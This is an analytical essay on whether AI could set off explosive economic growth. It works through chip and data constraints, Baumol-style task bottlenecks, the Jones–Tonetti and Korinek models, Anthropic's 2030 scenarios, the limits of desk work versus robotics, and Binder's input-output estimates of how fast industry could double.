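A lot depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models. If they could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many on the same chips. But that would be a one-time gain unless AI kept getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small models, but they find it unclear how far this goes.

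A shortage of chips may also limit the use of discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms raise efficiency by a factor of 2.5 a year in the largest models but only 1.5 in small ones. If the best ideas pay off only in ever larger models, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could find improvements they couldn't use. But researchers may have looked for such ideas because they expected more chips, in which case they would find other ideas if the supply stopped growing. Some models of the software loop leave this problem out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, explicitly omits shortages of computing for experiments and training, so its conditions for an explosion hold only where chips are not the limit.

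### Data and retraining

New models need training data, and the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress, according to Chan and colleagues. AI research may avoid this limit, as mathematics and coding partly have, because models can learn from their own attempts when a computer can quickly check the results. In biology, checking a result may require another slow experiment.

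A fixed training time rules out a singularity, as Ord showed, but progress could still be very fast. Three-month training runs would allow four generations of models a year. If each generation doubled software efficiency, efficiency would rise 16-fold a year, compared with roughly threefold in recent years.

Developers may be able to avoid part of the wait. Chan and colleagues mention improving a model repeatedly after its main training, and using more efficient methods to reach a given ability with less training. A company that wanted ever more capable models would probably use those savings for bigger training runs. Under a quality cap, it would have less reason to do that and could make the runs shorter instead.

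### Delay or prevention

A fixed stock of chips could prevent an explosion that runs on software alone. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ between researchers and computing is below 1, the loop can explode only if new algorithms get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, the outcome depends on whether $r$ for software exceeds 1.

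Outside that special case, the stock of chips isn't fixed. At its recent growth rate, the world's AI computing capacity would grow a thousandfold in less than six years. Laboratories can be built up too. In the condition $r + d > 1$, the research budget can pay for equipment as well as AI researchers, so a shortage of either delays growth until factories catch up. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies already spend higher revenue on more chips, but warn that the economy may not grow fast enough to keep paying for chips at this pace.

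A low λ causes only delay if $r$ stays the same, but a fixed maximum speed for research would stop ideas from driving ever faster growth. The effect of unavoidable waiting depends on how long each round of research takes. If new ideas alone had to make output grow 30% a year, each five-year round would have to raise productivity 3.7-fold, which is hard to imagine across a whole economy, while each three-month round would have to raise it only 7%. Growth can also come from adding workers and equipment, and an economy with cheap enough AI workers and equipment could keep building more of both while its laboratories waited for results.

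## Do the tasks that only people can do hold back all the rest?

Work that improves slowly can hold back a whole economy. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that performing a string quartet takes as many players and minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, while factories need fewer hours of work for each product. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly in step with factory pay, or few people would become musicians, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people keep wanting both, the slowly improving work takes a growing share of their spending, and overall growth drifts toward the rate at which that work improves. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

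Suppose an economy has two tasks of equal weight, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5. Machines do one task and get 10% more done each year, while people do the other and get the same amount done each year.

| Output of the machines' task | Total output | Share of spending on the machines' task | Total growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% | 3.3% |
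| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0% | 0% |

Total growth is the average of growth in the two tasks, weighted by each task's share of spending. As the machines produce more, their task's share of spending falls, so they add less to growth.

Computers show the same pattern. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of US business income that pays for information technology rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%, as prices fell faster than use grew. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) adds that US income per person grew about 2% a year throughout.

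In the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, growth can stay constant as long as machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Tasks automated earlier shrink as a share of spending, but newly automated ones offset the decline. On this view, steady automation produced the past century's steady growth of 2% a year. But if machines can never do some fixed set of essential tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

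### What unlimited software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn this idea into numbers. In their March 2026 draft, output combines many tasks, and machines or people can do each one:

$$Y = Z\left(\int_0^1 Y_i^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\,di\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad Y_i = \psi_{ki}K_i + \psi_{\ell i}L_i.$$

Here $\psi_{ki}$ is what one machine gets done on task $i$, $\psi_{\ell i}$ is what one person gets done, and $Z$ covers every other influence on productivity. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, but the tasks are complements because σ, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3, is below 1.

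Now suppose machines could do some of these tasks in unlimited amounts. Let $s$ be the share of today's spending that goes to them.

1. Under competition, a task's share of spending equals its share of the sum inside the large brackets. The other tasks therefore make up $1-s$ of that sum.
2. With σ below 1, the exponent on each task is negative. As the output of the automated tasks goes to infinity, their part of the sum goes to zero.
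3. The sum falls to $1-s$ times its old value, while output of the other tasks stays the same. Raising this to the outer exponent gives

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

Software accounts for about 2% of US output. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of output, or half of all labor income.

| σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
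|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

The draft gives 18% for cognitive work at σ = 0.3, but the correctly rounded figure is 19%. Conversable Economist reports that Charles Jones, in an article from summer 2026, also gets 19% from replacing all cognitive labor, which he counts as half of all inputs. With that share, the formula gives 19% when σ is 0.2.

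### Where the displaced workers go

These gains look tiny partly because the formula holds the output of the other tasks fixed. Under the formula, office workers whose jobs AI took over would produce nothing afterwards, although many of them could do other work.

The difference is easiest to see in an economy where people do all the work, spread evenly over equally important tasks. AI then takes over all but a fraction $m$ of the tasks and does them in unlimited amounts. If displaced workers stay idle, the formula applies with $1-s = m$, and output rises by a factor of $(1/m)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$. If they all move, each remaining task gets $1/m$ times as many workers. Those tasks now set the limit on output, so it rises by a further factor of $1/m$, for a total of

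$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)+1} = \left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}.$$

The table shows the result when people keep one task in 20.

| σ | Displaced workers stay idle | Displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 20 times |
| 0.2 | 2.1 times | 42 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |

Jones and Tonetti use the smaller factor when they discuss an economy with 95% of its tasks automated, though their full growth model lets workers move. Moving would also raise the 19% gain for cognitive work in the earlier table, to about 48% if displaced office workers doubled the workforce in all other jobs and the stock of machinery stayed the same.

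Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This is the table's result for σ = 0, the strictest case, so it is a cautious figure, assuming people can move to the remaining tasks. At 30% growth a year, output would take 11 years to grow 20-fold and 16 years to grow 72-fold.

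Not every displaced worker could move to the last human tasks, which might need rare skills or years of training. If only one in ten could, output at σ = 0.3 would rise about tenfold. That would still be a huge change, but growth of 30% a year could last only about nine years.

### When people become the scarce input

No economy will have unlimited AI, so the number of AI workers matters. Korinek and Suh find that people can stop being scarce even while some tasks still need them. Suppose each AI worker can do 95% of tasks exactly as well as a person and can't do the other 5%. A balanced economy then needs one person for every 19 AI workers. If there are fewer than 19 AI workers per person, some people still do tasks that AI could do, so each new AI worker frees a person for the human-only tasks. Output then grows in proportion to the total number of people and AI workers, whatever the value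 of σ.

| AI workers per person | Output if AI can do every task | Output if AI can do 95% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 41 | 38 |
| 100 | 101 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 72 |

The last column uses σ = 0.3 and leaves out equipment and land. The human tasks begin to hold output back at Binder's figure of 20-fold growth, and the ceiling is 72-fold. Between those two points, output keeps rising, but each extra AI worker adds less than the one before.

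Wages would show whether an economy had passed the threshold of 19 AI workers per person. Below that ratio, a person earns no more than an AI worker costs to run, because adding either one would raise output by the same amount. Above it, only people can do the work that is in short supply, so their pay rises. If tasks that only people can do severely held back growth, the people able to do them would therefore earn very high wages.

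### The race between automation and bottlenecks

The human share of tasks can also keep shrinking. If machines take over a fraction $x$ of the remaining human tasks each year, $m$ shrinks at the rate $x$. By the formula for workers who move, output per person then grows at about

$$\frac{x}{1-\sigma}.$$

If the supply of machines keeps up with the tasks they take over, growth of 30% a year with σ at 0.3 requires machines to take over about 17% of the remaining tasks every year, which halves the human share about every four years. Even with σ at zero, 23% a year would be enough. A low σ raises the pace that automation has to reach, but it can't stop growth while the human share keeps falling, which is why Davidson, Halperin and colleagues could find that fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks.

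Nobody collects data on how fast tasks have been automated, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. The tool listed tasks that businesses needed both in 1950 and today, and that people could in principle do, then estimated how far machines had taken over each one. In US private business, the estimated automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. At that pace, machines take over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, which halves the human share in about 41 years. Explosive growth would need automation about ten times faster.

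Jones and Tonetti use the estimate to work out how much of past growth came from automation. A firm hands a task to machines when they become as cheap as people, so the switch itself gains nothing. The gain comes afterward, as the machine keeps improving and the person hardly does. In their accounting,

$$\text{productivity growth} = \text{baseline} + s_K \times \text{gap}.$$

The baseline covers people's own improvement at their tasks and everything else in $Z$. Capital's share of income is $s_K$, and the gap is how much faster machines improve than people do. With σ at 0.3, automation at 1.7% a year accounts for labor productivity growth of 2.4% a year, slightly more than the 2.3% in the data. That leaves a baseline of about −0.1% a year. Total productivity grew 1.2% a year and capital earned 35% of income, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than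 people.

They then imagine that machines kept improving after 1950 but took over no new tasks. As the automated tasks got cheaper, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of the actual 42%. Rapid progress in machines would have applied to an ever smaller part of the economy. Productivity growth would have been at least 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a loss of 87%. If machines had instead stopped taking over new tasks in 1987, retail and software would have lost about half of their productivity growth, but the computer industry only a fifth.

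The 87% depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers, a method that Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic". If the true rate of automation were half the estimate, the gap between machines and people could be as small as 0.1 points, and the baseline could account for nearly all growth. The loss also varies with σ, from 57% at 0.1 to 134% at 0.5, and a loss above 100% would mean that productivity fell. The estimates have also changed between versions. Jones and Tonetti's January draft put machines at least five points ahead on a slightly different comparison, and Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributed around half of past growth to automation. The broad claim that growth needs new tasks for machines seems sound, but the exact share is very uncertain.

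### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on developing ideas that improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including those in research. They assume that ideas get harder to find at about the usual rate, with returns to research ($r$) of one third.

In the cautious simulation, machines at first improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in US business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. For about 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines can eventually do every task.

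In the fast simulation, machines across the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks must stay human forever. Charles Jones raises the growth figure for 2040 to 13% in slides from May 2026 for a talk called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the normal rate, so its dates are best read as intervals, with the explosion coming about 40 years after machines everywhere begin to improve like computers.

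The two simulations differ so much because of how strongly automation feeds back on itself. Jones and Tonetti give a rough measure of this feedback for the case in which the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it:

$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5\% + x/(1-\sigma)}{3\%}.$$

The 0.5% is an assumed rate at which people improve, and the 3% is total economic growth. Growth eventually explodes if Φ is above 1. Φ is about 2 in the fast simulation and just under 1 in the cautious one, where growth would rise toward 19% a year, but extremely slowly. If σ were 0.5, Φ in the cautious simulation would be 1.3 and growth would explode there too. With half the measured rate of automation, Φ would be below 0.6.

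Neither simulation includes AI that can do almost any job. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) points out that ideas in the model improve machines at every task in the same way, although firms would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. He also suggests adding digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, since slow growth in human labor is what slows the simulated economy most.

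Korinek and Suh also keep σ below 1. When machines take over a constant fraction of tasks each year, output in their model grows at about its historical pace. When machines reach full automation within 20 years, or within five, growth is roughly ten times faster, especially in the five-year scenario. They motivate those scenarios with a 2023 forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Models with weak links can therefore produce very different growth forecasts, depending on how soon machines learn the last tasks.

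### How strong is the evidence on σ?

Almost every estimate of how easily machines replace workers is below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 review of many studies that finds an average of 0.3, and two other papers with ranges of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These studies measure substitution between capital and labor rather than between tasks. When wages rise, firms can both hand more tasks to machines and change how much of each task they use. The estimates include both responses, while the σ between tasks covers only the second, so it should be lower still. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about a recent talk by Charles Jones, reports that he now uses 0.2.

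Every study draws on economies where people did much of the work, so the estimates are good evidence that today's tasks are complements but much weaker evidence about an economy in which machines do 95% of tasks almost for free. The formulas hold σ constant however lopsided production becomes, and that assumption matters a great deal near full automation. If people do one task in 20 and workers can move between tasks, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 lifts the ceiling on output from 72 times to 400 times.

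In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) describe an economy in which σ isn't constant. A shortage of any one task raises its value, but only up to a limit, after which people use other things instead. Output could then grow without end even if some tasks never expanded. They offer this as a theoretical possibility and don't test it against data.

### Would human-level AI leave any such tasks?

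The work left to people might not be essential to growth. In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, without which output can't keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed amount without holding back the rest. He suggests that energy, logistics and scientific research may be bottleneck work, while hospitality, crafts and literature may be supplementary.

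He then assumes that computers can do every task at some finite cost and that computing power grows without limit, so machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work. Suppose automating an essential task would cost 1,000 times what a person charges for it today. People keep the task at first. But as the rest of the economy grows, the shortage of their work drives up its price, and firms switch to machines once the price has risen 1,000-fold. The rising prices Baumol described therefore also increase the reward for automating tasks where productivity grows slowly. Restrepo finds that output then grows steadily, at the same rate as computing power, instead of reaching a singularity.

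His argument gives no date for the switch. Thompson and colleagues note that AI would still cost far more than people for many tasks. They cite an analysis of computer vision which found that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if automation costs halved every year. A cost that halves every year falls about a thousandfold in a decade, so the finding could hold only for tasks that are extremely expensive to automate now.

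Korinek and Suh consider whether the complexity of human tasks has a maximum. If it doesn't, some tasks will always be too complex for the machines that exist at the time, so full automation will never come and people may always have enough work. But the brain's finite computing power suggests that there is a maximum, and machines that keep improving would exceed it in finite time.

Human-level AI would match people on ability and price, so people would no longer do any task better or more cheaply. AI doesn't have to surpass people, because a task stops being a human bottleneck as soon as AI can do it equally well. People would still do work that customers or laws reserve for them, such as professional sport, and physical work if the AI has no suitable body. The weak-links argument is therefore strongest before human-level AI arrives. Jones and Tonetti themselves find that growth explodes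 once machines have taken over the last weak links.

The argument is still a good reason to doubt that AI capable of most tasks will have most of the effect of full automation. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects growth to speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. In his slides, he cites Hinton's 2016 claim that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more, because they do much besides read scans.

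Forecasts of when AI will be able to do the last human tasks differ by decades. Jones and Tonetti name some that seem likely to stay human for several decades, including running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a dementia patient through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. He thinks the remaining limits will then be inputs such as energy. His forecast assumes that rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks will extend to robots. Charles Jones points to the slow spread of self-driving cars, which is still under way more than 20 years after driverless vehicles competed in a US government race in 2005.

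## What if AI does desk work but not physical work?

Most models of explosive growth assume that AI can do every job, but it might learn to do only the work that people do at a computer. Investment could then increase the supply of labor for work such as accounting and engineering, but not for physical work.

### How much work is desk work?

Epoch AI's *consequences of automating remote work* used GPT-4o, an older language model, to sort the tasks in a US government database of occupations. GPT-4o classed 34% of them as work a person could do remotely. Epoch AI also cites the economists Dingel and Neiman, who found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home and that those jobs accounted for 46% of wages. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader category, "cognitive occupations", which covers management, professional, sales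 and office jobs, and 62% of workers hold one.

The broad figure includes nurses, teachers and shop assistants, who do much of their work in person. In Epoch AI's data, only 13% of occupations could do all five of their most important tasks remotely. AI confined to computers would therefore take over parts of many jobs but few whole ones. People would still do most construction, repairs, cleaning, cooking, farming and hands-on care.

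Desk work's share of pay is a better measure of its importance for growth than its share of jobs, because pay reflects how much the work adds to output. Korinek and colleagues assume that workers receive 60% of US income. If desk work earns 46% to 62% of wages, it then accounts for 28% to 37% of output. The one third that Jones and Tonetti assume is near the middle of that range.

### What unlimited desk work would add

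Epoch AI estimates that automating all remote work would double US output in a pessimistic case and raise it more than tenfold in an optimistic one. Jones and Tonetti's gain of about 19% is far smaller than even the pessimistic figure, though the two calculations use nearly the same formula. They differ in the elasticity of substitution (σ) and in how many displaced office workers move to physical jobs. The table shows output as a multiple of its present size, assuming AI does unlimited remote work and that work makes up 34% of the total.

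| σ between remote and physical work | Nobody moves | Half move | Everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.75 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 1 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Epoch AI's optimistic case sets σ at 10. Its main evidence is the pandemic, when roughly a third of US workers switched to working from home and output fell by only about 9%, partly because millions of people stopped working altogether. But those who switched mostly had jobs that could be done from home, so their experience doesn't show that office work can replace physical work such as roofing. Government spending also propped up output.

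Epoch AI also points to research that estimates a σ of around 4 between skilled and unskilled workers. That comparison is weak too, because skilled workers can take manual jobs such as painting, which software can't do. σ would also probably fall as desk work grew, because firms would first replace the physical work that is easiest to replace, such as visits to a bank, leaving work that computers can't replace. A value below 1 seems more likely for an economy with almost unlimited desk work.

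### The Anthropic scenarios

Korinek and colleagues wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the Claude models. They work out what AI could do to the US economy by 2030 if it affects only cognitive work. They calculate their extreme scenario as follows.

1. AI can handle 50% of the work people do, measured by pay.
2. Firms use it for 60% of that work, so AI does or assists with 30% of the total.
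3. Each of those tasks costs 55% less, which is a gain of 0.8 in logarithms.
4. Labor earns 60% of income, so productivity rises by about $0.6 \times 0.30 \times 0.8$, or 14%. The exact solution is 13%.
5. AI does 90% of its tasks without a person. This doesn't change the productivity gain, but it shifts work from people to machines, so firms invest more. The capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would have been without AI, and GDP 32% larger.

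More than half of the extra GDP therefore comes from the extra capital.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
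| Pay in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +34% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. For mid-2026, they start with AI able to handle 14% of work and people using it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. In the extreme scenario, the 1.4% share grows about 20-fold in three and a half years.

The companion web page, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, describes AI in the extreme scenario as more productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge tasks, and says this would probably require AI that improves itself. AI as described there exceeds the quality cap, but the equations don't require that. AI of ordinary human quality would produce the same numbers if it did the work for 45% of the price.

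Anthropic has a commercial interest in how powerful people expect AI to be, though it published the criticisms that outside economists made of a draft. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, partly because physical tasks hold research back and partly because better ideas in the model don't lead to more automation.

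The scenarios stop at 2030, largely because the model leaves out robots. Its equations can be extended to a case, still without robots, where AI does all the work in cognitive occupations at the extreme scenario's cost and everyone it displaces finds another job. Output would then be about 2.4 times what it would have been without AI, or 4.1 times if investors supplied all the capital firms wanted at today's rate of return. At the 2030 pace, the economy would reach those levels in another five to eight years. Growth would then fall back unless AI's work kept getting cheaper, and even if AI did desk work for free, output would rise only about sevenfold.

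### From remote work to robots

Binder doubts that AI could master desk work without also becoming able to do physical work. Remote jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, he argues, so AI that could do all remote jobs would need spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. It could use the same skills to operate a robot.

His best evidence is teleoperation, in which a person controls a machine from a distance. People have handled radioactive material this way since the late 1940s, and have since used it to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. Amputees have farmed and welded with a simple two-pronged hook. Machines can therefore do a lot of skilled physical work if something competent controls them.

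*Remote Labor Index* (2025), which introduces a test of AI on remote-work projects, supports part of this argument. It argues that AI able to automate all of today's remote work would probably have general cognitive skills and could take on new jobs as they appeared. Binder extends this claim to physical work.

Binder's conclusion depends largely on what counts as a remote job. Controlling a robot from a computer is one, so if AI can do every remote job, the conclusion follows almost by definition. But AI could be excellent at software, accounts and legal work long before it can do every remote job. Teleoperation shows that a person can control the robot, but that person uses physical skills built up over a lifetime.

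Binder also argues that robots would quickly pay for themselves. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour work for all 168 hours of the week saves $5,040 a week and earns back its price in six weeks. If it replaces only a 40-hour shift, payback takes 25 weeks, or almost a year if the robot works at half a person's speed. Even that would be an excellent return unless repairs and computing were very expensive. It is less certain that the robot could do the whole job.

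### What robots can do in 2026

According to Binder, robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and language models can direct robot arms and fly drones. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. But Binder is arguing for rapid automation and gives no success rates for any of these tasks.

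For a robot doing physical work, reliability matters more than a good demonstration. If a job has 100 steps and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes the job without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 90%. A robot that can notice and correct its own mistakes doesn't need to be as accurate, but this helps less with mistakes that are hard to fix, such as cutting a water pipe, than with easy ones, such as dropping a box.

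Unreliable robots could still be useful with human help. If each one needed three minutes of help an hour, one person could look after up to 20 of them, and more as the robots improved.

Training data is another obstacle. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but no comparable record of physical work exists. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to automate physical work later than cognitive work, partly because data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. Developers now record people operating robots remotely. A thousand operators working 2,000 hours a year at $30 an hour would produce two million hours of recordings for $60 million, plus the cost of the robots. A thousand times as many hours would cost $60 billion in wages, a small fraction of what the world spends on AI infrastructure in a year. Money alone therefore seems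 unlikely to be the obstacle, unless robots need far more data than that or learn little from the recordings about unfamiliar places.

Controlling a body may also take more computing than desk work. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers struggle with movements that people find easy. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which machines take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92, and workers keep roughly half of all income in between. Those dates are based on an assumed computing requirement, not on measurements of robots. The laundry and box-folding demonstrations suggest that an 80-year gap is too long, but they are weak evidence that robots will soon work unsupervised on building sites.

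### Human hands under AI direction

Before robots are ready, AI could raise physical output by directing human workers. Davidson and Hadshar imagine manual workers wearing phones or other sensors so that AI can watch them work and advise each one. AI could also improve factory layouts and adjust the plans for a large project as work proceeds. Human-quality AI would be enough for most of this, since the main benefit is that every worker gets a capable supervisor. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that such close monitoring could greatly reduce workers' freedom.

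They estimate, in what they call a rough research note, that physical output could rise about tenfold. The table compares their figures with a more cautious estimate. That estimate assumes that AI closes a third of the gap between average and top workers and a quarter of the gap between average and top firms, and that half of remote workers move to manual jobs.

| Source of the gain | Davidson and Hadshar | Cautious estimate |
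|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| Better-run firms | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| More manual workers | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| Combined | about 10 times | 2.5 times |

The lower figure seems more plausible. Studies within firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, but some of that difference comes from strength and years of practice, which advice through a headset can't supply. Top firms also tend to have better equipment and better workers, so multiplying the gains for firms by the gains for workers counts part of the same advantage twice. The extra manual workers would also need tools and vehicles.

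### A one-time rise or an explosion?

If σ between desk work and physical work is below 1, AI that only does desk work can raise output only up to a ceiling. With σ between 0.3 and 0.5, unlimited remote work multiplies output by 1.2 to 1.5 before anyone changes jobs. Using AI to direct manual workers could multiply that by another 2.5 to 10, for a total increase of 3 to 15 times. If this happened over a decade, output would grow by 12% to 31% a year and then slow down. The top of that range would briefly count as explosive growth, but it relies on the tenfold estimate.

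With σ at 1, output has no ceiling, but growth still might not accelerate. Capital earns 40% of income in the Anthropic model, and desk work accounts for another 28% to 37% of output, so the returns to accumulable inputs ($d$) would be between 0.68 and 0.77. With returns to research ($r$) of 0.32, the sum $r+d$ would be between 1.00 and 1.09. At the low estimate of the desk-work share, the economy would be almost exactly at the threshold for accelerating growth. At the high estimate, growth would still take nearly 80 years to rise from 10% to 30%, even if AI and equipment could do all the research without human physical work.

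Automating desk work alone could make growth explode if σ were well above 1, meaning that people and firms readily accepted digital work in place of physical work. The pandemic evidence doesn't make that likely for housing, food or factories. Robots are a more plausible route, because automating desk work would push up manual workers' pay and give firms more reason to build them. The gains from desk work might last a decade or so, and if capable robots arrived within that time, growth might not slow before they began to drive it. If they took several decades longer, output would make a large one-time rise and growth would then slow until they arrived.

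## How fast could factories, robots and power plants multiply?

Even if robots could do any physical job, an economy would still have to build tools, factories and power plants for them. In the growth formulas in earlier sections, cheap AI labor can make up for missing equipment. A stricter test is to assume that AI workers use the same equipment people use today, then calculate how quickly industry could produce more of it. Economists can do this with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other.

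### Two industries that supply each other

Suppose an economy has only power plants and machine factories. In a power plant, three machines generate one unit of electricity a year. In a factory, one machine uses half a unit of electricity to make one new machine a year. Nothing wears out, and every new machine goes into one of the two industries.

If the economy has 250 machines, it should put 150 in power plants and 100 in factories. The power plants then generate 50 units of electricity, exactly what the factories need to make 100 machines. The next year it has 350 machines, which it splits 210 to 140. Machines and electricity both grow by 40% a year, doubling in about two years. Any other split would produce fewer new machines, because there would be too little electricity or too few factories.

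John von Neumann showed how to find this maximum for any number of industries. The equation is

$$x = Ax + Dx + gKx,$$

where $x$ lists the output of each industry and $g$ is the growth rate. Per unit of output, $A$ gives the goods an industry uses up, $D$ the replacements for worn-out equipment, and $K$ the equipment it needs. In the example, growth would fall from 40% to 20% if people kept half the new machines for other purposes, and to 31% if each machine took an extra year to install.

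### The same sum for 402 industries

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s and in 1945 used them to project US steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder applies von Neumann's method to the 2017 US tables, which cover 402 industries. He replaces all workers with robots and computers, otherwise leaves production methods unchanged, and finds that physical output could double about once a year.

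The technical version, Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses 398 of the industries. It assumes that a $30,000 robot replaces four workers, since it can run all week, and that a $425,000 server does the thinking for about 130. The table shows the doubling time in years as Binder adds each complication.

| | Plants run today's hours | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 1.1 | 0.8 |
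| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Plus more expensive mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Plus construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Plus consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Factories, robots and power plants could multiply quickly mainly through reinvestment. By Binder's count, the US produces roughly $20 trillion a year with about $34 trillion of productive capital. If all that output were new productive capital, the stock would grow by 59% a year, before subtracting wear. People actually consume about four fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because there would be no one to staff extra factories. Binder finds that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

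This largely answers the earlier worry that Erdil and Besiroglu's AI workers had too little equipment, because Binder's tables fix how much equipment is used to produce each unit of output. The result also holds across countries. On a coarser set of tables, doubling times with free labor range from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data have known problems.

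Other parts of the result are less secure. Binder writes in his article that robots and chips ten times as expensive would not slow growth significantly, but in his technical tables they raise the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years when plants run day and night. The slower case in the last row of the table works out at 26% a year, below the 30% line. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from about 1% of output today to 17%. Leontief's success with steel is weak evidence that input-output tables still hold after a change that large.

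Binder counts physical output rather than GDP. As machines became cheap, each doubling of their number would add less to GDP than the last, so GDP could grow more slowly than his figures suggest. A reader who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, since Binder assumes that AI can run the robots and that owners want to expand.

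### Starting from today's economy

A real economy would start with the wrong mix of industries. Suppose the two-industry economy has 240 of its 250 machines in power plants, which mostly serve households, and the other 10 in factories. Every new machine then goes into a factory until the two industries are in balance.

| Year | Machines in factories | All machines | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
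| 0 | 10 | 250 | 4% |
| 1 | 20 | 260 | 8% |
| 2 | 40 | 280 | 14% |
| 3 | 80 | 320 | 25% |
| 4 | 160 | 400 | 40% |

The factories double every year from the start, but the whole economy takes nearly five years to double, compared with two years once it has the right mix.

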